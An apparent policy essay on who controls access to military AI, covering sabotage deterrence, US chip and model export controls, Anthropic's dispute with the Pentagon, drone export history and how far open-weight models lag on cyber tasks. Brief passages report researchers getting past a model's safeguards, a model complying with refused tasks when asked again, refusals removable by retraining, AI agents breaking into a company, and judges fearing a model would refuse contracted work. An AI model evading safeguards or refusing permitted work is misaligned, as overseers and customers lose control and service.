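A state that is behind in AI might sabotage its rival's computers even if it would never start a nuclear war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a theory of deterrence on this, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Fujimoto and Benz summarise MAIM as a regime in which rivals answer any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. A rival might begin by spying and then secretly corrupt a training run. If that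 failed, it could attack the data centre or its power supply, first through computer networks and finally with missiles. Because each government would know this, none would make such a bid.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this situation. They want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities. The idea is attractive because it protects the laggard without requiring the leader to give anything away or the laggard to trust a promise.

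In the example, successful sabotage that kept the laggard's later chance at 0.4 would raise the value of its future from 0.4 to 1.2, a gain of 0.8. If the attempt itself loses the laggard 0.2, it is worth making whenever the chance of success is above 25%. But the leader can retaliate, and if that raises the loss to 0.8, sabotage is not worth trying even when success is certain.

Critics question whether governments could detect a bid for dominance and whether they could stop it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments might miss a breakthrough that came from better methods instead of more chips, or might attack a harmless project by mistake. The forecaster Peter Wildeford doubts that a state could be confident of setting a rival's project back for long with one strike, and he thinks it unclear what would justify a strike. These criticisms matter more for MAIM than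 they would for nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could overlook, while under MAIM a government has to act beforehand, on a guess about what a rival's computers will soon be able to do.

Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates this year, which shows that such sites are vulnerable. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. But striking the territory of a nuclear power would be much more serious, and the number of targets is growing. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* projects 391 large AI sites by 2030. An attack would also come too late if the developer had already finished training and copied the weights elsewhere.

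Secret interference with a training run therefore seems the most believable threat but also the least stabilising. If it works, the victim may mistake it for an ordinary software fault and learn nothing about its rival's limits.

### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made a more general argument for equality in 1981, when he proposed that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. He argued that leaders can persuade themselves they will win a conventional war quickly, but not a war in which even a few enemy warheads might reach their cities. He expected new nuclear states to be as cautious as the old ones, because they would face the same danger. He also thought they would not need equal arsenals, since a small force that could survive an attack would be enough to deter one.

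Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz for years, replied that organisations control nuclear weapons and do not behave like a single careful person. Officers follow routines, hide mistakes and tend to favour preventive war more than civilians do. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile launched from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone was running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. Sagan thought new nuclear states might have weaker safeguards, and less time to correct an error because their enemies were often next door.

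India and Pakistan provide evidence on both theories. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, they fought a war in the mountains around Kargil. That is hard to explain if nuclear weapons make leaders as cautious as Waltz believed, but the war stayed small, and Waltz could reply that nuclear weapons kept it small. No false alarm has yet led to nuclear war, although some came close and nine nuclear-armed states are a small sample.

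Waltz's argument is weaker for military AI. Nuclear weapons deter because everyone knows what they do and because a state that has been attacked can still use them. Nobody can be sure what a rival's AI will do in a war, and giving two states the same targeting software does not guarantee that the victim of a surprise attack could retaliate. If both believe their own programmers are better, each may expect to win. Sharing military AI would deter attacks only if it helped states protect their means of retaliation, for example by giving them better warning.

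Sagan's objections apply more easily to military AI, because software errors are common and wider access means more armies running systems they have not tested well. If each army with an AI warning system had a 1% chance per year of a serious false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 18% with two such armies (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 63% with ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Most false alarms would not start a war, and training armies to test the systems would make false alarms rarer. But a leader that shared the software without the training would increase the risk of false alarms while trying to reduce the dangers of a concentrated lead.

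### Trump's refusal to share

The United States does not intend to share its lead with China. After three days of talks with Xi Jinping in Washington, President Trump told reporters on 26 September 2026, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Three days later he objected that joint development would give China immediate access to what only the United States knows, according to Lee's *트럼프 "초지능(SI) 개발 억제하지 않을 것"*, published by the South Korean agency Newspim.

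Trump's position makes sense on the numbers above if he thinks China will not attack, because the leading country then loses by sharing. But his other remarks make an attack slightly more likely. He has said that "whoever wins AI wins", in News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026), and on 29 September he added that there may be no second place. If Chinese leaders believed this, they would expect to have almost no bargaining power in the future, and in the example a laggard that expects this has the strongest reason to fight.

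They probably don't believe it. China was willing to set up a channel for AI incidents at the same summit, and Epoch AI says open-weight models such as those from China's DeepSeek are not too far behind the best in quality. A one-year lead in models may matter very little in a war that begins five years from now.

### A lead held by one coalition

Some people who accept that a lead is dangerous want a group of allies to hold it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted democracies to secure the supply of chips, deny adversaries access to them and gain a clear military advantage. They would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace plan is similar, though it puts safety rules first.

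A coalition might be more careful than two equal rivals. If it were a year ahead, it could spend six months testing a dangerous system and still be in front, while a rival only a week ahead would risk losing its lead by waiting. A coalition may also be necessary to keep the lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in computing fragile because power grids, permits and political opposition are slowing construction in the United States. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

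Some allies make things the leading country cannot do without, so in principle they could restrain it if it abused its power. But Taiwan depends on American protection and would find it very hard to refuse to supply the United States with chips. Members with less to offer would have hardly any influence. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology coalition, in February 2026, and Gupta describes the result as "managed dependency" on terms set in Washington. Membership gives such a country better access than it would have outside, but the supplier can still cut it off.

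The coalition would also look more threatening to China, the state it excluded. If pooling resources reduced China's later chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.1, its future would be worth 4 × 0.1 − 0.4 = 0, and the most it could get from peace would fall from 1.4 to 1.0. The members could try to make up for this by promising to leave China's nuclear deterrent alone, without sharing their best models. They would give up less than they would under equal access, but China would have to believe that they had stopped looking for its submarines.

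## Who decides access today

The US Commerce Department has much of the say over which states may use the strongest AI. No treaty or coalition decides this. The department uses export controls, which are laws that require a licence to send a good, software or technology abroad or to a foreign person. Since January 2025 it has written such controls for chips, model weights and the use of models over the internet. The American companies that own the leading models also set limits, and Anthropic has spent much of 2026 in court over limits it placed on use by the US armed forces.

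### Chips and rented computing

The earlier American controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing time on them from data centres in countries such as Malaysia, without any chip entering China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of export controls, the analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, a top customer of Oracle and Google. He said Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese firms.

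The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted remote access to advanced chips in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company from a listed country. A company is from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The list consists of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 of these, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The list also includes Haiti and the Central African Republic, which are not contenders in AI.

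The rule sets the limit at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

> 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 per chip
>
> 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That limit is low. If an H100 costs $30,000, 760 of them cost about $23 million. They are roughly 0.004% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of top speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that American officials chose in 2025 to identify the largest models. The rule therefore applies to customers who could not train a frontier model in any useful time. But 760 chips are more than enough to run a finished model or retrain a small one to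 recognise tanks.

A Chinese company might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten data centres. To prevent this, the rule combines the chip counts of "linked data centres", which share workloads as if they were a single site. Ten unlinked centres would probably each fall outside the rule. They could not easily train one large model together, but each could run its own copy of an existing model.

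The rule also covers middlemen. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier may need a licence if the data centre's customer is, for example, a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese one. Suppliers must therefore obtain records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

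The rule still applies after chips are delivered. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer next year will need a licence for chips it already has, even if it bought them lawfully for other work. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that data centres run by American companies are not exempt from this part of the rule.

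### Five countries that need a licence

Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. The bureau thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with forbidden users, and smuggling gives it some reason to think so. It will decide each application partly on the quality of the country's export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026). The bureau can add more countries, and it threatens import restrictions against those that tolerate evasion. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but the bureau's summary names only the five countries above.

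The licence requirement does not apply if a company based in the United States owns the recipient and the supplier files monthly reports. Amazon could fill a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian company or the Brazilian army would need one. This exemption may reduce smuggling, but it also steers these countries towards renting from American firms, which leaves them more exposed if those firms or the US government cut them off.

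Friendly states face obstacles too. The rule requires factories to treat certain advanced chips as restricted unless the designer has the bureau's approval or qualifies as "authorised". Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so each needs the bureau's approval.

### A military reason and a civilian test

The bureau justifies the rule largely by military dangers, arguing that rented computing could help train models that support weapons development, espionage and cyber attacks. But it applies the rule based on where a customer has its headquarters, so the same limit covers a Chinese hospital chain and a Chinese missile designer.

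The only civilian exemption is for commercial recommender systems, software used solely to rank or suggest products and content. A Chinese video app can rent any number of chips to choose the next clip, as long as someone files a report, but the exemption does not cover cancer research. This narrow exemption is easy to describe, whereas a broader one for civilian work would be hard to police, because data centre operators often cannot see whether a customer is training a model to translate contracts or to read intercepted messages.

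Licensing officers review applications case by case, so they can consider the purpose. The bureau had already moved towards this approach in January, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened some chip sales to China to case-by-case review. How well the rule separates military from civilian use will therefore depend on decisions that officials mostly make in private.

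The rule's legal basis may also be weak. The bureau used to advise companies that renting out computing was not an export, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over such rentals but has not become law. WilmerHale therefore questions whether the bureau has authority for every part of the rule. The firm also sees signs of a dispute inside the government, because the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

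### The rule that ranked every country

The November rule also formally ended a more ambitious scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It sorted the world into three tiers:

- Companies from the United States and 18 favoured allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy chips almost freely.
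- Most other countries could import a limited quantity, about 50,000 H100s each by the end of 2027, with more for companies that met security conditions.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau, could expect a refusal.

The middle tier included NATO members such as Poland, as well as India, Israel and Switzerland. For these states the rule was nearly the opposite of equal access, because it assigned countries to tiers by name and gave them no clear way to move up.

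The rule was also the first American attempt to control model weights themselves. A developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though companies from the 18 allies could generally have received them without one. Open-weight models were exempt, since a licence achieves little once anyone can download the file. The rule did not stop foreign customers from using a closed model whose weights stayed in the United States.

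A threshold based on training compute cannot separate military from civilian use. A model above it might only answer tax questions, while a program that guides a drone to a tank needs only a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so the models below any fixed threshold become more capable each year.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the bureau announced on 13 May 2025, two days before compliance was due to begin, that it would not enforce it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). The American chip makers' trade association, SIA (2025), had complained that the rule put country quotas on mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". The association had an interest in opposing the quotas because its members sell the chips, but it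 was right that the quotas did not take into account how buyers used them.

The replacement loosens restrictions on most countries and tightens them on the listed ones. A buyer in Poland or India no longer faces a national quota. But according to WilmerHale, the limit on computing power for Chinese customers is less than half the amount that the old rule let companies export without a licence as a small order.

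The bureau removed the control on weights and did not replace it. The developer now mostly decides who gets the weights, by publishing them, licensing them to selected customers or keeping them private. If the developer publishes them, neither it nor the government can take them back.

### Eighteen days in June

Access to a model over the internet is much easier to withdraw, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports, another American company had warned officials that researchers had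 found a way past the safeguards and could use the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws.

Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone in the world.

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved the model for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The EU agency ENISA remained excluded, and the letter did not cover users of Fable 5. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

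The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. If anyone could get past the safeguards, the models would have been almost as useful to criminals and hostile intelligence services as to defenders. But a nationality test was poorly suited to that danger. An American criminal could have bypassed the safeguards the same way, and the test treated a Canadian law firm and a Russian intelligence officer alike. Officials probably chose it because export law was the tool they had, and that law is better at separating foreigners from Americans than attackers from defenders.

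Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start on attackers, but for two weeks even American operators of critical infrastructure could not use Mythos 5.

The order stretched the law in several ways. One of its two legal grounds was a regulation against helping military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to people from every country. It also treated a customer's use of a model as an export, although the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on somebody else's computer was not one. Mayer Brown calls the result unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but because the government retreated, a court may never rule on it.

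For a foreign army, the legal argument matters less than the timing. Even an American ally's army could lose access to a model it relied on, without warning, because of a fault in the safeguards that had nothing to do with the army's own conduct.

### Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon

Suppliers also decide what customers may do with a model, and their limits can apply even to a government that has every other kind of access. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers, and signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic that July. In September 2025 it asked for Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". According to court papers summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous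 warfare.

The talks failed. On 4 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, in two notices under different laws. Officials had normally kept this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. It stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepts that the military must make operational decisions and describes his two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use. The distinction is real, since a company can refuse to supply autonomous weapons without choosing targets. But it is harder to maintain during a war, when someone has to decide whether a particular drone swarm counts as fully autonomous.

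The Pentagon describes much wider limits than Anthropic, which says only two restrictions remained. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He asked who was in the department's supply chain besides weapons developers. If the terms did forbid all weapons work, most of the department's contractors could hardly use Claude.

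A federal appeals court in Washington gave the Pentagon a better argument when it upheld one of the designations by 2–1 on 25 September. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the judges thought officials could reasonably fear that the model would refuse work the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not on its motives.

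This reasoning is too broad. Anthropic objects that the judges extended a law meant for hostile foreigners to potentially every government contractor, since most software has limits its maker chose. The Pentagon could also have ended its own contract without forbidding its contractors to use Claude on Pentagon work.

OpenAI's position makes the Pentagon's objection harder to understand. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its contracts with the department exclude mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon therefore seems willing to accept similar limits from another supplier. OpenAI's terms may leave officials more room for interpretation, or the quarrel with Anthropic may have become partly personal. In August a federal judge in California,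 Rita Lin, struck down the other designation after finding that the department had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, which violated the company's right to free speech.

As of late November 2026, the designation that the Washington court upheld remains in force. Anthropic asked that court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Other parts of the federal government may still use Claude.

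The Pentagon took a long time to replace Claude. It kept using the model in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. On 11 September, about six months after the designation, it was still preparing to finish the move, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon chose the timing and had several American companies competing to take over, advantages that a smaller military would lack if it lost its model overnight.

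### Which controls a state can live with

| Control | Whom or what it excludes | Does it separate military from civilian use? | How quickly access can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 chip rule | Companies from listed countries, above about 760 H100s; unlicensed buyers in five more countries | Hardly, apart from recommender systems | New deliveries can stop at once; installed chips keep running |
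| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Most of the world, to differing degrees | No | Weights already delivered would have stayed |
| June 2026 order | Every foreigner, and in practice everyone | No | As soon as the developer switches the model off |
| Anthropic's limits | Two kinds of use | It forbids one military use and allows others | As soon as the developer changes the model or the service |

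Only the supplier's limits depend mainly on what the customer does. Even these limits do not distinguish defence from attack, since a ban on fully autonomous weapons could cover a gun that shoots down missiles. They also bind only one company's customers, so a government that dislikes them can go to a competitor.

The right-hand column matters most to a government deciding how far to rely on American AI. Suppose the Brazilian army wants software to search satellite images. If it buys its own chips, it needs an American licence, but the US government cannot easily switch the chips off once they are running in Brazil. Proposals to build monitoring or remote controls into chips could change that. If the army rents computing from an American company's data centre in São Paulo, it can start sooner, but it can also be cut off more quickly. If it pays for a closed model such as Claude, it also depends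 on the developer's terms and on the US government not issuing another order like the one in June. An open-weight model that runs on a few hundred older chips may be less capable, but the army would not need anyone's permission to keep using it.

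## How military AI spreads when access is unequal

An army that runs an open-weight model on its own chips needs no supplier's permission, and no supplier can hold it to any conditions. Opponents of export controls make a wider claim, that refusing to supply a military capability spreads it more than supplying it under supervision would. The claim has three premises:

1. States still want a capability after a supplier refuses it.
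2. They have other routes to it.
3. Those routes spread it further, and with fewer conditions, than supervised access would.

People who argue this way usually give evidence for the first two premises and assume the third. But refusing to sell can do less harm than selling, even when it doesn't stop every buyer. If a supplier turns down ten states and four find what they want elsewhere, six still don't have it.

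### Five routes around a refusal

| Route | What the state gets | Would the route exist if nobody refused anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | A model it can keep, retrain and run in private | Yes, because developers publish models for their own reasons |
| Rival exporters | A weapon or service on the rival's terms | Probably, but with fewer customers |
| Chip diversion | Computing power | No, because nobody smuggles what anyone may buy |
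| Theft or imitation of models | A copy, or something close to one | Partly, because thieves also want to save money |
| Civilian drones and software | Cheap parts and programs that an army can adapt | Yes |

Only chip diversion clearly depends on a refusal. It also matters more than the number of smuggled chips suggests, because a useful model needs far fewer chips than a frontier model does. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model it released in January 2026. Suppose a state had 760 H100s, about the limit in the new American chip rule, and ran them at 40% of top speed:

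> 5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 19 million seconds, or about seven months

This leaves out experiments and failed runs, which also take a lot of computing. Still, a smuggler who diverted a few thousand chips could supply a serious national project.

A developer can also imitate a model it cannot obtain. In distillation, it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. This is one government's allegation against a rival country's company. If it is true, it counts partly against the claim that AI spreads because access is refused, since Moonshot would have learned from a service that Anthropic sells.

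### Armed drones and the missile regime

Armed drones are a good test of the claim because the United States restricted their export for years while other countries sold them. The restriction came from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The regime also covers drones, because large ones can carry heavy loads a long way. It now has 35 members.

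The strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime includes any drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Members are supposed to presume strongly against exporting these drones, whatever the buyer wants them for. The United States exported drones in this category, which includes its MQ-9 Reaper, to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, but was much more reluctant to sell them to partners in the Middle East.

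The United States attached conditions to the drone sales it did approve. Buyers have to promise to use the drones only for their stated purpose and not to copy, modify or pass them on without consent. American officials then check how buyers use them. Supervised access to a weapon would work roughly like this.

China is not a member of the regime, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. The Congressional Research Service cites press and expert reports that China has nonetheless exported drones in the category the guidelines restrict most. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told The Cipher Brief that tight American limits had given China an opportunity to build military ties with American partners such as Jordan. At the time, more than 15 countries had armed drones, and he said most had bought them from China.

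Turkey has belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime since 1997 and has found customers for its Bayraktar TB2 drone without breaking the regime's rules. The TB2 is lighter than the Reaper and has a shorter range, so it falls under looser terms, according to Reporter.gr's Greek account of Reuters reporting. Turkey had earlier tried to buy armed drones from the United States and met opposition in Congress, which gave it another reason to build its own. That opposition may have helped make Turkey an exporter, although Turkey was already developing drones and might have sold them anyway.

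### What the statistics show

In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) built a dataset of many countries from 1994 to 2019 to study which ones sought armed drones and which obtained them. They found that security threats, such as terrorism, and a country's type of government both mattered.

In a summary of the study listed by Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research, a forum user writes that until 2010, government type made no significant difference to whether a country pursued armed drones. The user adds that non-democracies became significantly more likely to obtain them from 2011 to 2019, and attributes this to China's entry into the export market.

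This supports the premise that buyers have other routes. It does not show that American refusals brought China into the market, since China also had commercial and diplomatic reasons to sell drones. A count of countries with armed drones also cannot show whether they would have used American ones more carefully. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) note in their Foreign Affairs article *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates carried out deadly drone attacks in Libya and Yemen. But the Saudi air force also killed many civilians in Yemen with American-made aircraft and bombs, which it had bought under American conditions. The conditions on a supervised sale may therefore do too little to support the argument.

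### From refusal to competition

The United States has since loosened its rules, largely to win back customers. In 2017 it began asking the regime's other members to relax the guidelines for some drones. In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat certain large drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as part of the less restricted category, even though the guidelines had not changed. President Biden kept that policy.

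In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 Reaper drones to Saudi Arabia. An American official told Reuters that the United States aimed to become the leading drone supplier instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China.

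The US Commerce Department relaxed its drone export rules in August 2026, partly because buyers could already get similar products elsewhere. Drones that fly for less than three hours and less than 300 km can now be exported to most destinations without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*. The old flight-time limit was 30 minutes. The department kept stricter controls on drones with certain thermal cameras and navigation equipment, because an adversary could buy a cheap drone and remove the valuable parts.

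Not all supporters of loosening the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) claim that doing so will reduce the number of drones. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* openly argues for the "targeted proliferation" of better American missiles and drones. E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* agrees that the regime helped China enter the market, but expects looser rules to lead to still more armed drones. The two articles differ mainly on whether it matters who supplies the drones.

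China also puts conditions on its exports. On 19 October 2026 it announced that from 18 November it would tighten controls on some higher-risk drones and parts while easing them on common civilian products, as Chen (2026) reports in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, published in the state-owned Global Times. A buyer that the United States turns down may therefore still face scrutiny from China, though probably on different grounds.

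Iran is a better example of restrictions pushing a state towards making its own weapons. After decades of arms embargoes, it became one of the two largest exporters of military drones. The United States and Iran account for 86% of these exports, according to figures from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, cited in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026). But Iran supplied Russia mainly because Russia was at war and needed drones, so a country's refusal to sell weapons only partly explains where weapons go.

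### Why drones are an uncertain guide to AI

Refusing to export military AI could fail more or less badly than refusing to export armed drones did. The United States first fired missiles from a drone in combat in 2001, and few countries had armed drones until China became an important exporter about ten years later. Software could spread much faster, because publishing a model's weights makes it available to every country at once.

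A supplier can supervise the use of a closed AI model far more closely than the use of a drone. Once a Reaper drone is in Saudi Arabia, the United States can inspect it and complain about its use, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can read each request, refuse some of them and end the service. Supervised access to AI could therefore come with much stronger conditions than supervised access to drones, although those conditions make armies want their own models.

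Refusing to supply a technology should work better while it depends on something scarce. Several countries could build a medium-sized drone by 2011, but hardly any can make the chips used to train frontier models. An American refusal to share a frontier model might therefore last for some time, but refusing to sell target-lock software for small drones would achieve very little, since a Ukrainian firm already sells it cheaply.

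### How far behind open-weight models are

If excluded states can download open-weight models, refusing them access to closed models delays them by roughly the time that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and estimated a lag of about eight months.

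The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber skills, which have clearer military uses. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. It also uses a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, whose 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added a cyber estimate for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

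| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Average of the leading models since January | 4 |
| CAISI | Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's October figure does not show that the gap has widened again, because it is based on a different measure.

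A lag measured in months can also understate a large difference in ability when the leading models improve suddenly, as they did in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish that month. On the 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. The testers also gave it 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It never turned any of them into the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

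An attacker doesn't always need the best model. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, which suggests that it could compromise a small, weakly defended network if someone first gave it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run military network should be much harder to compromise.

GLM-5.3 has done something closer to a real attack. Epoch AI reports that the model turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla publishes the code of these fixes before the updated browser reaches users, so an attacker with the model could exploit the flaws in the meantime. A state with a downloaded model therefore has a useful cyber tool even if it is seven months behind.

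Safeguards add little to the delay. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but it usually complied when the testers asked again. Anyone with the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing. The same freedom also helps defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

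### Commercial models as a source of military intelligence

Some critics think both sides of the debate over access focus on the wrong problem. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that ordinary commercial models already spread the ability to watch people and find targets. They object that policy focuses on whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

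Their argument starts with the text and images used to train large models, which include personal information about civilians. A model can retain some of this information, and researchers have extracted private training data by questioning models, without access to the weights. The authors conclude that an adversary could use a commercial model to learn about a population and choose people to watch or attack. Because no known method reliably prevents this, they think restrictions on weights and computing power don't address the risk. They would keep personal data out of commercial models and consider separating military AI from those models entirely.

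A limit on training compute misses many military systems, since a small model that an army builds for one task can do that task better than a large general one. Some commercial products also seem to be moving towards military work. Microsoft suggested to the Pentagon that OpenAI's image generator could help computers recognise conditions on a battlefield, and the contractor Primer advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources.

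The evidence for Khlaaf and colleagues' central claim is weaker. They acknowledge that Lavender and The Gospel, the Israeli systems they use to show the danger of targeting from personal data, are not general-purpose models of this kind. An army also needs to know where someone is today, and a model that finished training last year does not contain that information. Phone records and location data from commercial brokers would be much more useful. General models seem more dangerous as tools for sorting such data than as sources of it, so removing personal information from their training data would not solve the whole problem.

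They also go too far when they call keeping weights private futile. If adversaries could easily reconstruct a closed model by querying it, open-weight models would hardly lag behind closed ones. But the lag is only months, so they are right more broadly that withholding weights does little to stop an army that already has its own data.

### Armies and armed groups

Public evidence of armies using open-weight models is sparse, partly because an army can run such a model without telling anyone. In one documented case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company could not enforce them on anyone who already had the weights. The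 researchers' paper did not show that any Chinese unit had put ChatBIT into service. Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and contractors could use Llama.

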